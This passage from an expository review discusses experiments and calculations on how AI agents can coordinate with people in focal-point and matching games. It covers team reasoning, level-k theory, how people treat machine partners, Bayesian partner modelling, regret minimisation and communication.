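Most of the coordination experiments described so far used students. Dai, Zheng and Zizzo (2020), in *Theories of reasoning and focal point play with a matched non-student sample*, compared 42 students at Renmin University in Beijing with 62 Chinese tax administrators attending a training course there. The administrators were mostly older but also highly educated, and many Renmin graduates take similar jobs. If groups this similar behave differently, less similar groups probably do too.

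Each person played four pie games like those of Crawford and colleagues, in which partners try to choose the same slice. The computer rotated the pies at random, so players could not use position to coordinate. Two slices had identical or mirror-image payoffs, and the third paid both players less. Team reasoning therefore predicts that players will choose the third slice, while level-k theory predicts that they will choose one of the other two. The payoffs below are in yuan, and 100 yuan was worth about $15.

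| Two similar slices | Third slice | Administrators who chose the third slice | Students who chose the third slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/100 and 100/100 | 90/80 | 18% | 19% |
| 100/90 and 90/100 | 80/70 | 10% | 7% |
| 100/100 and 100/100 | 90/90 | 21% | 26% |
| 100/90 and 90/100 | 80/80 | 24% | 48% |

The groups differed clearly only in the game with the 80/80 slice (p = 0.013), and one such result among four comparisons is borderline evidence. The Chinese students' 48% in this game is close to the 44% that Faillo and colleagues found in Trento for the same game with payoffs of 10, 9 and 8 euros, so here they behaved more like Italian students than like Chinese administrators.

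Dai and colleagues don't know why the administrators were less drawn to the equal split. Age did not predict individual administrators' choices. The administrators may have worried about what their colleagues would think of giving up money for equality.

Two administrators would match about as often as two students in this game (34% and 36%), but an agent's best choice would depend on which group its partner came from. If people treated the agent like any other partner, an agent that chose the equal slice would earn a student partner about 38 yuan on average, compared with less than 30 for either of the other slices. An administrator would earn only about 19 yuan if the agent chose the equal slice, and more than 30 if it chose either of the others.

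### One level above the person

Level-k theory suggests that a level-2 agent should coordinate well with people who reason at level 1. Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez (2025), in *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, tested this in a simulated burning building. A medic and a firefighter each chose one of two rooms to search, without communicating, to rescue as many people as possible between them. In some rounds they did best in the same room, because the firefighter could hold back the flames for the medic. In others they did best in separate rooms, or one room was the better choice for both.

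The level-1 agent learned which kinds of room had led to good results and ignored its partner. The level-2 agent predicted what a level-1 partner would choose and responded to that. In simulations, pairs with one agent at each level did best. The researchers then had 194 people play 90 rounds each, and hid the partner's choices so that they could not reason above level 1.

People averaged 0.64 with the level-2 agent and 0.65 with the level-1 agent, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible result in each round to 1 for the best. They averaged 0.54 with a partner that chose at random and 0.86 with one that chose optimally. The level-2 agent assumed the right level for its partner, but its model of a level-1 player predicted at most 65% of people's choices. The model predicted 80% when Seow and colleagues fitted it to each person's choices afterwards. An agent can't do this with someone it has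 just met, because it has no record of that person's choices.

### Feeling close to a partner

If people reason as a team, those who identify more with their partner should be more likely to choose the team's best option. Level-k theory gives no obvious reason to expect this. In *Testing team reasoning*, Thom, Afzal and Gold (2023) looked for this link in games much like the lever game. Players saw a row of cards marked with payoffs, such as several 10s and a 9, and had to choose exactly the same card as their partner. The computer shuffled the cards separately for each player, so players could tell them apart only by their payoffs. Afterwards, players chose from a series of overlapping circles to show how close they felt to their partner.

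The first experiment involved 632 students online. The researchers tried to make half of them think in terms of "we". These students counted words such as "we" and "our" in a passage, had a partner with the same nationality and political preference, and shared a lottery that could triple both players' winnings. They did not feel measurably closer to their partners than the other students did, and they did not choose the team's best option more often. But across both halves, students who felt closer chose it slightly more often. The correlation was 0.18, so closeness accounted for about 3% of the variation.

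In the second experiment, 220 people came to a laboratory in pairs of friends and played 20 games with either their friend or a stranger. Pairs who chose the team's best option more often also matched more often. Friends felt much closer than strangers, but they chose the team's best option in an average of 10.0 games, compared with 9.6 for strangers. Feeling closer predicted choosing it more often among strangers (correlation of 0.25) but not among friends (0.07).

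Thom and colleagues then grouped the players by their overall pattern of choices:

| | Team's best option | Highest payoff | Lowest payoff or odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers online | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Strangers in the laboratory | 46% | 40% | 14% |
| Friends in the laboratory | 21% | 59% | 21% |

Friends seem to have tried to predict each other instead of reasoning as a team, but their guesses about whether a friend cared more about matching or about the size of the prize bore little relation to what the friend reported. Friends also matched no more often than strangers.

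The link between closeness and team reasoning is weak evidence that one causes the other. Players rated their closeness after the games, so their choices could have influenced the ratings. A level-k theorist could also explain the three patterns by supposing that players had different ideas of how a level-0 player chooses. Some might expect a level-0 player to choose at random, some to favor the odd one out, and some to weigh oddness against payoff. But that wouldn't explain why people who felt closer chose the team's option more often.

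The shares in the table are more useful to an agent than the correlation. If 40% of strangers pulled the 0.9-point lever, the agent should pull it too, because that is the better choice as long as more than about 11% of them do. In Beijing, fewer people chose the 90/90 slice, and there were only two better-paying slices instead of nine levers, so the agent should choose the 90/90 slice only if more than about 36% of people do. An agent that doesn't know how many team reasoners it will meet can therefore rely on team reasoning more safely when there are many identical options.

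### Believing that a partner is more capable

People's choices can also depend on how capable they think their partner is. Alaoui, Janezic and Penta studied this in games where the players prefer different matches and no option stands out. In their model, a player alternates between insisting on their own favorite and giving way, and stops when another step of thinking doesn't seem worth the effort.

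Suppose your favorite match pays you 70 and your partner's favorite pays you 50. Changing your mind could gain you up to 70 if you plan to give way, but only 50 if you plan to insist, so you are more likely to stop thinking at a point where you plan to insist. Two players who consider themselves equally capable will both tend to insist and fail to match. If they agree, rightly or wrongly, that one of them is more capable, that player expects the other to stop thinking sooner and insist, and so gives way. The player they consider less capable then gets their favorite.

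In an experiment at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, 149 people took a reasoning test and learned whether they had scored High or Low. They then played with both High and Low scorers. The table shows how often they insisted on their own favorite, which paid them 51 in one version and 70 in the other, while their partner's favorite always paid them 50.

| Player and partner | Insisted when it paid 51 | Insisted when it paid 70 |
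|---|---|---|
| High with High | 54% | 68% |
| High with Low | 35% | 37% |
| Low with Low | 53% | 60% |
| Low with High | 63% | 60% |

As the model predicts, High players gave way much more often to Low players than to each other, while Low players treated both kinds of partner about the same. This improved coordination only modestly. At these rates, a High and a Low player would match 54% of the time in the 51 version, compared with 50% for two players with the same label. In the 70 version, mixed pairs would match 53% of the time, compared with 44% for two High players and 48% for two Low players. The labels had a larger effect on whose favorite the pair matched on. In the 51 version, mixed pairs would match on the Low player's favorite 41% of the time and on the High player's 13%.

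Alaoui and colleagues used another game to check whether the labels had simply given players a convention of favoring the Low player. In this game, their model predicts that High players will insist more often against Low players than against each other. High players insisted 25% of the time against Low players and 23% against each other, a difference that could easily be chance. In a version with different payoffs, for which the model makes no prediction, the figures were 35% and 19%. These results count against such a convention, but they give the model little support.

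The labels mattered less when the players' interests aligned. In a Stag Hunt, between 74% and 88% of people chose the cooperative option in every combination of their own label and their partner's.

These results suggest that when a person thinks they and the agent prefer to match on different options, the agent's choice should depend on how well the person thinks it reasons. If they think it reasons better than they do, they will probably insist on their own favorite, as Low players did, so the agent should choose that option. If they think it reasons worse, they may give way, so the agent should choose the option they think it prefers. The agent therefore needs to know how well people think machines reason.

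### How deeply people expect a machine to reason

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the number game, in which players try to name two-thirds of the average number. They played in groups of three, once against other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. They named 29 on average against people and 23 against the language models. The share naming zero, the equilibrium, rose from 4.2% against people to 15.3% against the models.

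Eleven students named zero against the models. Six said the models could reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate by naming the same number, so that everyone would share the prize. Both models were early versions, and both named 50. Any student who named a lower number beat them, so overestimating the models did no harm in this game.

The evidence that people reason differently against models is not very strong. Every student played against people first, so they could have learned from that practice before playing against models. Excluding the one session that began with the game against people reduces the average difference from 6 points to 4.1, which is no longer statistically significant.

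The students' high opinion may be accurate for newer models. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that leading models can reason more deeply than people in repeated rock-paper-scissors.

The number game is not a coordination game, and its implications for coordination depend on the payoffs. In the lever game, which level above 0 people attribute to the agent makes no difference. When the players prefer different matches, level-k choices alternate from one level to the next, so a person who attributes one more level to the agent may switch between insisting and giving way. The prediction is clearer in Alaoui and colleagues' model, where a person who thinks the agent is more capable should insist.

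### How people treat a machine partner

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) compared how people in the United States treated human and AI partners in four games, each played once for money. They told participants that the AI was being developed to reason like a human, and they made it cooperate as often as people did.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
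|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

People expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human would, but they were more willing to take advantage of the AI than of a human. In the Trust game, the second player knew that the first had cooperated, and could choose 70 points for each of them or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player. In the lever game, nobody can gain at their partner's expense, so the results from Trust and the Prisoner's Dilemma are little evidence of how people would play it.

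Chicken is closer to a coordination game with unequal payoffs. Each player wants to insist while the other gives way, and both get nothing if both insist. People gave way to an AI less often than to a person, which is another reason for an agent to expect people to insist. But two players who both give way earn 70 points each in Chicken and nothing in a game where they have to choose the same option.

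The Stag Hunt is the only one of the four games in which both players prefer the same matching outcome, and there the difference between human and AI partners could have been due to chance. Players got 100 points each for hunting the stag together, 50 for hunting hares, and nothing for hunting the stag alone. A purely self-interested player should hunt the stag if they think their partner is more than 50% likely to do so. 79% of people predicted that the AI would, so they didn't need to think of themselves and the AI as "we" to choose the stag.

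Across the games, people who cooperated with an AI were more likely to give selfish reasons, and less likely to mention mutual interests, than those who cooperated with a person. This difference could matter more in the lever game, where a self-interested player has a reason to pull the 0.9-point lever only if they expect their partner to pull it too. People may therefore choose that lever less often with a machine than with a person, even though they hunt the stag about equally often with either.

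How people treat a machine also depends on where they live. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the Trust and Prisoner's Dilemma experiments with 600 people in Japan. As second players in the Trust game, 56% cooperated with an AI and 66% with a person, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rates were 42% and 41%. People who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 out of 6 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. The study included no coordination game, but its results are a reason for agents not to assume that people elsewhere share Americans' attitudes to machines.

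The agent's own behavior also affects whether people cooperate. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) reports that people who exchanged messages with a new partner in each round cooperated with fair-minded agents as much as with other people, but less with selfish agents or agents that always cooperated. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-5.2, and letting them chat once before playing raised cooperation from 49% to 84%. Both experiments used games in which players are tempted to take advantage of each other, so the gains might differ in size in a coordination game. An agent that has to choose at the same time as a stranger, without talking, can't use either method.

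### Can an agent be part of "we"?

Some of these findings are relevant to a philosophical dispute about whether an artificial agent can be a team member in the sense that team reasoning requires.

The best argument that an AI agent can use team reasoning is that a program can carry out every step of it, and the joint planners that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built already do much of this. A program can also identify with a pair, meaning that it treats the pair as a single agent with a single goal, without having feelings about its partner.

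The best argument against assuming team reasoning is that a team member must have a point of view of their own to set aside. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people cooperate partly because each recognizes that the other is also giving something up. A machine that only pursues the objective its developers gave it has no competing interest to give up, or at least people may think so. Sugden's version of team reasoning makes the problem worse because it requires every member to benefit. If the agent gains nothing from a match, there is no mutual advantage, and the agent looks more like the person's tool than a partner.

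This objection is strongest for games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating means passing up a higher payoff. In the lever game, neither player sacrifices anything by joining the team's plan, since two players who don't follow it can expect only about 0.11 points each. Developers could also have the agent act for someone who benefits from a match, which would restore the mutual advantage, but people may not respond to this. In later experiments by Karpus and colleagues, participants who learned that the AI was earning money for an institution still exploited it in the Trust game.

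The two sides disagree about whether identifying with a group is only a way of reasoning or also requires interests of one's own. Developers can leave that question open, because the person's choice depends on what the person believes. For Gold and Sugden, all the members must know that everyone identifies with the group, so a person who doubts that the agent does has no reason to do their part, even if the agent would have done its own. Bacharach's circumspect team reasoner needs less assurance. In the lever game, they will pull the 0.9-point lever if they think the agent is more than about 22% likely to reason as a team.

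Researchers could find out how many people meet that condition by having them play the lever game with a partner described either as a person or as an AI agent. Barak and Costa-Gomes list coordination games among the settings where researchers still need to study how people play with language models. If fewer people pulled the 0.9-point lever with an agent than with a person, the agent should still pull it as long as their share stayed above 11% and the rest had no favorite among the other levers.

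## What a wrong assumption costs the agent

An agent with a wrong theory of people loses points only when the theory leads it to the wrong choice, and how many it loses depends on the payoffs. Experimenters have reported how often people chose each option, but not which option would have been best for an agent playing with them. The expected payoffs here are therefore new calculations from the experimenters' figures, and they assume that people would play with an agent as they played with each other.

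### The break-even share

Suppose a match on any of n options that the agent can't tell apart pays H, and a match on one distinct option pays h. If a share s of people choose the distinct option, it earns the agent s × h on average. Picking one of the others at random earns (1 − s) × H/n. The distinct option is therefore the better choice when

s > H / (H + nh).

In Hu and colleagues' lever game, n is 9, H is 1 and h is 0.9, so the break-even share is 1/9.1, or about 11%. People have played three similar games, with several payoffs of 10 and one of 9, in experiments by Bardsley and colleagues in Amsterdam and Nottingham and by Faillo and colleagues in Trento.

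| Game | Break-even share | Chose the 9 | Agent's average from the 9 | Agent's average from a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three 10s and a 9 (Amsterdam) | 27% | over 60% | over 5.40 | under 1.33 |
| Four 10s and a 9 (Nottingham) | 22% | 23.9% | 2.15 | 1.90 |
| Two 10s and a 9 (Trento) | 36% | 13.5% | 1.21 | 4.33 |

In Nottingham, people chose the 9 about as often as random choosers would, so team reasoning described them poorly. An agent that assumed team reasoning would still have made the slightly better choice, but the 10s would have been better if exactly 20% of people had chosen the 9. In a sample of 100 people, the standard error on this share is about 4 percentage points, which is too large to tell the two cases apart.

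The result also reverses if the agent can guess slightly better than chance which 10 people prefer. Picking a 10 at random matches a quarter of the people who chose one. If the agent could match more than about 28% of them, a 10 would be the better choice.

The agent might gain that much insight from an option's position. In Trento, both players saw the same arrangement of circles. When one of the two similar circles was on the left, 61% of choices between those two were for the left one. This preference hardly helps two people match each other, but an agent that always chose the left circle would match these people 1.22 times as often as a random chooser. In the lever game, the same advantage would raise the break-even share only from 11% to 13%.

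### The cost over several games

Assuming team reasoning would have hurt an agent most in the Trento game with payoffs of 10/9, 9/10 and 8/7, where it would have led the agent to choose 8/7. Only two of the 126 students chose that circle, while 62 chose each of the other two. These totals combine both roles, so they don't show how many students chose their own favorite. Without knowing that, an agent could still toss a coin between the two popular circles and have an even chance of matching any of the 124 students who chose them, whatever their reasons.

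The table compares that coin toss with choosing the third circle, as a team reasoner would. The amounts are average earnings per player in euros. The last row covers all nine games in which the two theories make opposite predictions.

| Mirror-image circles | Third circle | Agent chooses the third circle | Agent tosses a coin between the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/9 and 9/10 | 8/7 | 0.12 | 4.67 |
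| 10/10 and 10/10 | 9/9 | 1.21 | 4.33 |
| 10/9 and 9/10 | 8/8 | 3.49 | 2.68 |
| 10/9 and 9/10 | 9/9 | 6.21 | 1.47 |
| 11/9 and 9/11 | 10/10 | 8.89 | 0.56 |
| Average of nine games | | 3.34 | 3.16 |

An agent that used one theory for all nine games would have earned about the same with either, so choosing the wrong one costs little on average. But it would have earned over a third less than the €5.33 it could have averaged by making the better choice in each game.

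An agent would make the better choice in all nine games if it chose the third circle whenever that circle divides the money more equally than the other two do, and otherwise tossed a coin between those two. But this rule is based on the results of those same games, so it needs a test on new ones. It would have failed in Amsterdam, where every option paid both players equally and most people chose the 9.

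### Updating beliefs about a partner

An agent can avoid committing to one theory by treating team reasoners and level-k players as two types of partner, as in ad hoc teamwork, and giving each a starting, or prior, probability. After watching the partner act, it multiplies each type's probability by how likely that type was to act that way, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose an agent is about to play the game with three 10s and a 9. It thinks there is a 20% chance that its partner is a team reasoner, who chooses the 9 nine times out of ten, and an 80% chance that they are a level-k player, who chooses it one time in ten by mistake. The overall chance of a 9 is

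0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%,

which is just below the break-even share of 27%, so the agent should pick a 10.

Now suppose the agent has seen this person choose the 9 in an earlier round with someone else. The probability that they are a team reasoner rises to

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 69%.

The chance that the person will choose the 9 again is now 65%. The agent should choose it too, because the 9 is worth 5.88 on average and a 10 is worth 1.15. If the person had chosen a 10 instead, the probability that they were a team reasoner would have fallen to about 3%, and the agent should have stayed with the 10s. The agent can expect to earn 2.47 if it chooses without seeing anything, and about 3.70 if it watches one round first.

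Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, found that the agent's predictions eventually become correct if the partner's type never changes and the agent initially gave the true type some probability. They also found several ways this method can fail.

A partner may switch types. In one of their examples, one type always chooses A, another always chooses B, and the partner switches unpredictably between the two. Once the agent has seen both actions, it has ruled out both types and can't predict anything. An agent that allows for mistakes avoids this, but can still draw the wrong conclusion. In the example with the 10s and the 9, seeing the person choose a 9 and then a 10 returns the agent to its original 20%, even though neither type describes the person if they changed their way of reasoning between rounds.

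This is a serious problem with people, since most of the Trento students switched between the two kinds of reasoning from game to game. An agent should therefore start with a separate prior for each game. In the game with the 8/7 circle, the prior for team reasoning would be about 1.6%. Even if seeing the person choose a 9 in another game multiplied the odds of team reasoning by nine, its probability would rise only to about 13%, and the agent would need about 39% before choosing the 8/7 circle.

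An agent can allow for a partner who switches between types by adding the probabilities each type assigned to the partner's actions instead of multiplying them. Albrecht and colleagues show that the agent can then learn how often the partner uses each type, but that it can also be misled when the types overlap. Suppose one type always chooses A and another chooses A or B equally often. If the partner always chooses A, the agent should eventually become convinced that they are the first type, but with addition its belief in that type never rises above two-thirds.

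*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes another approach for agents built on language models. The agent assumes that its partner's behavior is fixed during a short stretch of play but may change between stretches. The agent needs to observe several actions, so this method is more useful in a long shared task than in a single choice.

Every type the agent considers may also be wrong. Albrecht and colleagues describe a partner who alternates between left and right, while the agent considers only "always right" and "left, right, right". Each hypothesis is correct about half the time, so the agent can keep revising its beliefs without finding the pattern. Albrecht and colleagues developed a statistical test that an agent can run during play to check whether a hypothesis fits. More computing power doesn't remove the problem. *RecBayes* (2025)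 can identify a team in environments with nearly a million states, even without seeing its teammates' actions, but only if it already knows that team.

Prior probabilities can affect an agent's payoffs long after it has identified its partner's type. Albrecht and colleagues tested ten ways of setting these priors in 78 small repeated games, always including the true type among ten possible types. The agent often found the true type within three to five rounds, but different priors still led to different long-term payoffs because they changed the agent's first moves and therefore how the partner responded. An agent that starts by pulling a 1-point lever may likewise teach a person to do the same, even if that person would have accepted the 0.9-point lever.

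### Choosing for the smallest regret

When an agent has no good basis for a prior, it can prepare for its least favorable partner. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, compare two ways to do this. The agent can maximize its payoff with the worst partner, or it can minimize its largest regret. Regret is the gap between what the agent earns with a partner and the most it could have earned with that partner.

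In the lever game, suppose that other people either all pull the 0.9-point lever or each pick a 1-point lever at random. An agent that pulls the 0.9-point lever has a regret of at most 0.11, which is all it could have earned on average with people who pick at random. An agent that pulls a 1-point lever could have a regret of 0.9. The 0.9-point lever is safer because its largest possible regret is smaller.

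If the agent can randomise, it should pull the 0.9-point lever 89% of the time to minimise its largest regret, but only 11% of the time to maximise its worst payoff. Maximising the worst payoff gives great weight to the random choosers, with whom the agent can't do well anyway.

Villin and colleagues saw a similar effect in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent that maximised its worst-case payoff prepared for a partner who always defected and never learned how to respond to one who cooperated. Its largest regret with its training partners was 9.00 points, compared with 3.79 for the agent trained to minimise regret.

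The results were different in a cooking game with unfamiliar artificial partners. The agent trained for the best worst-case payoff averaged 196 points across partners and 66 with its worst partner. The regret-trained agent averaged 172 across partners and 65 with its worst. An agent trained with an equal mix of partners averaged 151 and 34, so both kinds of training for bad partners helped. No people took part in these tests.

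The regret rule can also lead to a bad choice if the agent takes unrealistic partners seriously. If the agent considers every share from 0% to 100% possible and doesn't randomise, the rule selects the distinct option whenever h is greater than H/n, which is also when a team reasoner would choose it. In the Trento game with the 8/7 circle, the agent would therefore pick the circle that almost nobody chose.

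The agent should count only the shares it finds plausible. The difference in expected payoff between the options changes linearly with the share, so the agent can compare the midpoint of its range with the break-even share. If it thinks between 0% and 20% of people will choose the 8/7 circle, the midpoint is 10%, far below the break-even share of 39%. If it thinks between 0% and 40% will pull the 0.9-point lever, the midpoint is 20%, above the break-even share of 11%. *ROTATE* (2025) restricts the possibilities in a related way. It trains an agent with the teammates that cause it the most regret, but requires those teammates to be competent.

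### Asking or signalling first

Sometimes the agent can avoid guessing. *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2021) considers an agent that can ask a teammate about their goal. Asking uses up one of the agent's turns and answering uses up one of the teammate's, so asking is worthwhile only if the answer is likely to improve their later choices enough to make up for the lost time.

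How much the agent earns depends heavily on what it asks. Suppose 40% of people would pull the 0.9-point lever. An agent that pulls it without asking then earns 0.36 points on average. The table shows what the agent could earn with each kind of communication, before any deduction for communicating.

| What the agent says | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.36 |
| "Will you pull the 0.9-point lever?" | 0.43 |
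| "Which lever will you pull?" | 0.96 |
| "Let's both pull the leftmost 1-point lever." | 1.00 |

The yes-or-no question reveals whether the person will make the team reasoner's choice, but people who answer "no" could still pull any of nine levers. The question is worth at most about 0.10 points, whatever share of people would pull the 0.9-point lever. Suggesting a lever is worth far more than finding out how the person reasons. It requires only that both players can identify the lever, for example by its position, and that the person accepts.

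Suppose the agent and the person play several rounds without learning any results until the end, and agreeing on a lever takes up the first round. If guessing earns g points per round, agreeing first is better when there are more than 1/(1 − g) rounds. With 40% of people pulling the 0.9-point lever, agreeing first is better if there are at least two rounds. If 95% did, guessing would earn 0.855 points per round, and agreeing first would be better only with at least seven rounds.

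In some games, asking the other person what they will choose is hardly ever worthwhile. When matching on one option pays 2 and matching on the other pays 1, more than 96% of people choose the option that pays 2. An agent that does the same earns at least 1.92 on average, so even perfect communication could add no more than 0.08.

A signal is useful only if the person is likely to understand it. In the cat-and-dog game, removing the wall guarantees the pair 5 points after the deduction for removing it. Using the light signal deducts nothing, but the pair gains 10 points if the person reads it correctly and loses 10 otherwise. If the person reads it correctly with probability r, the signal is worth 20r − 10 points on average. The agent should therefore use the light only if r is above 75%, and otherwise remove the wall.
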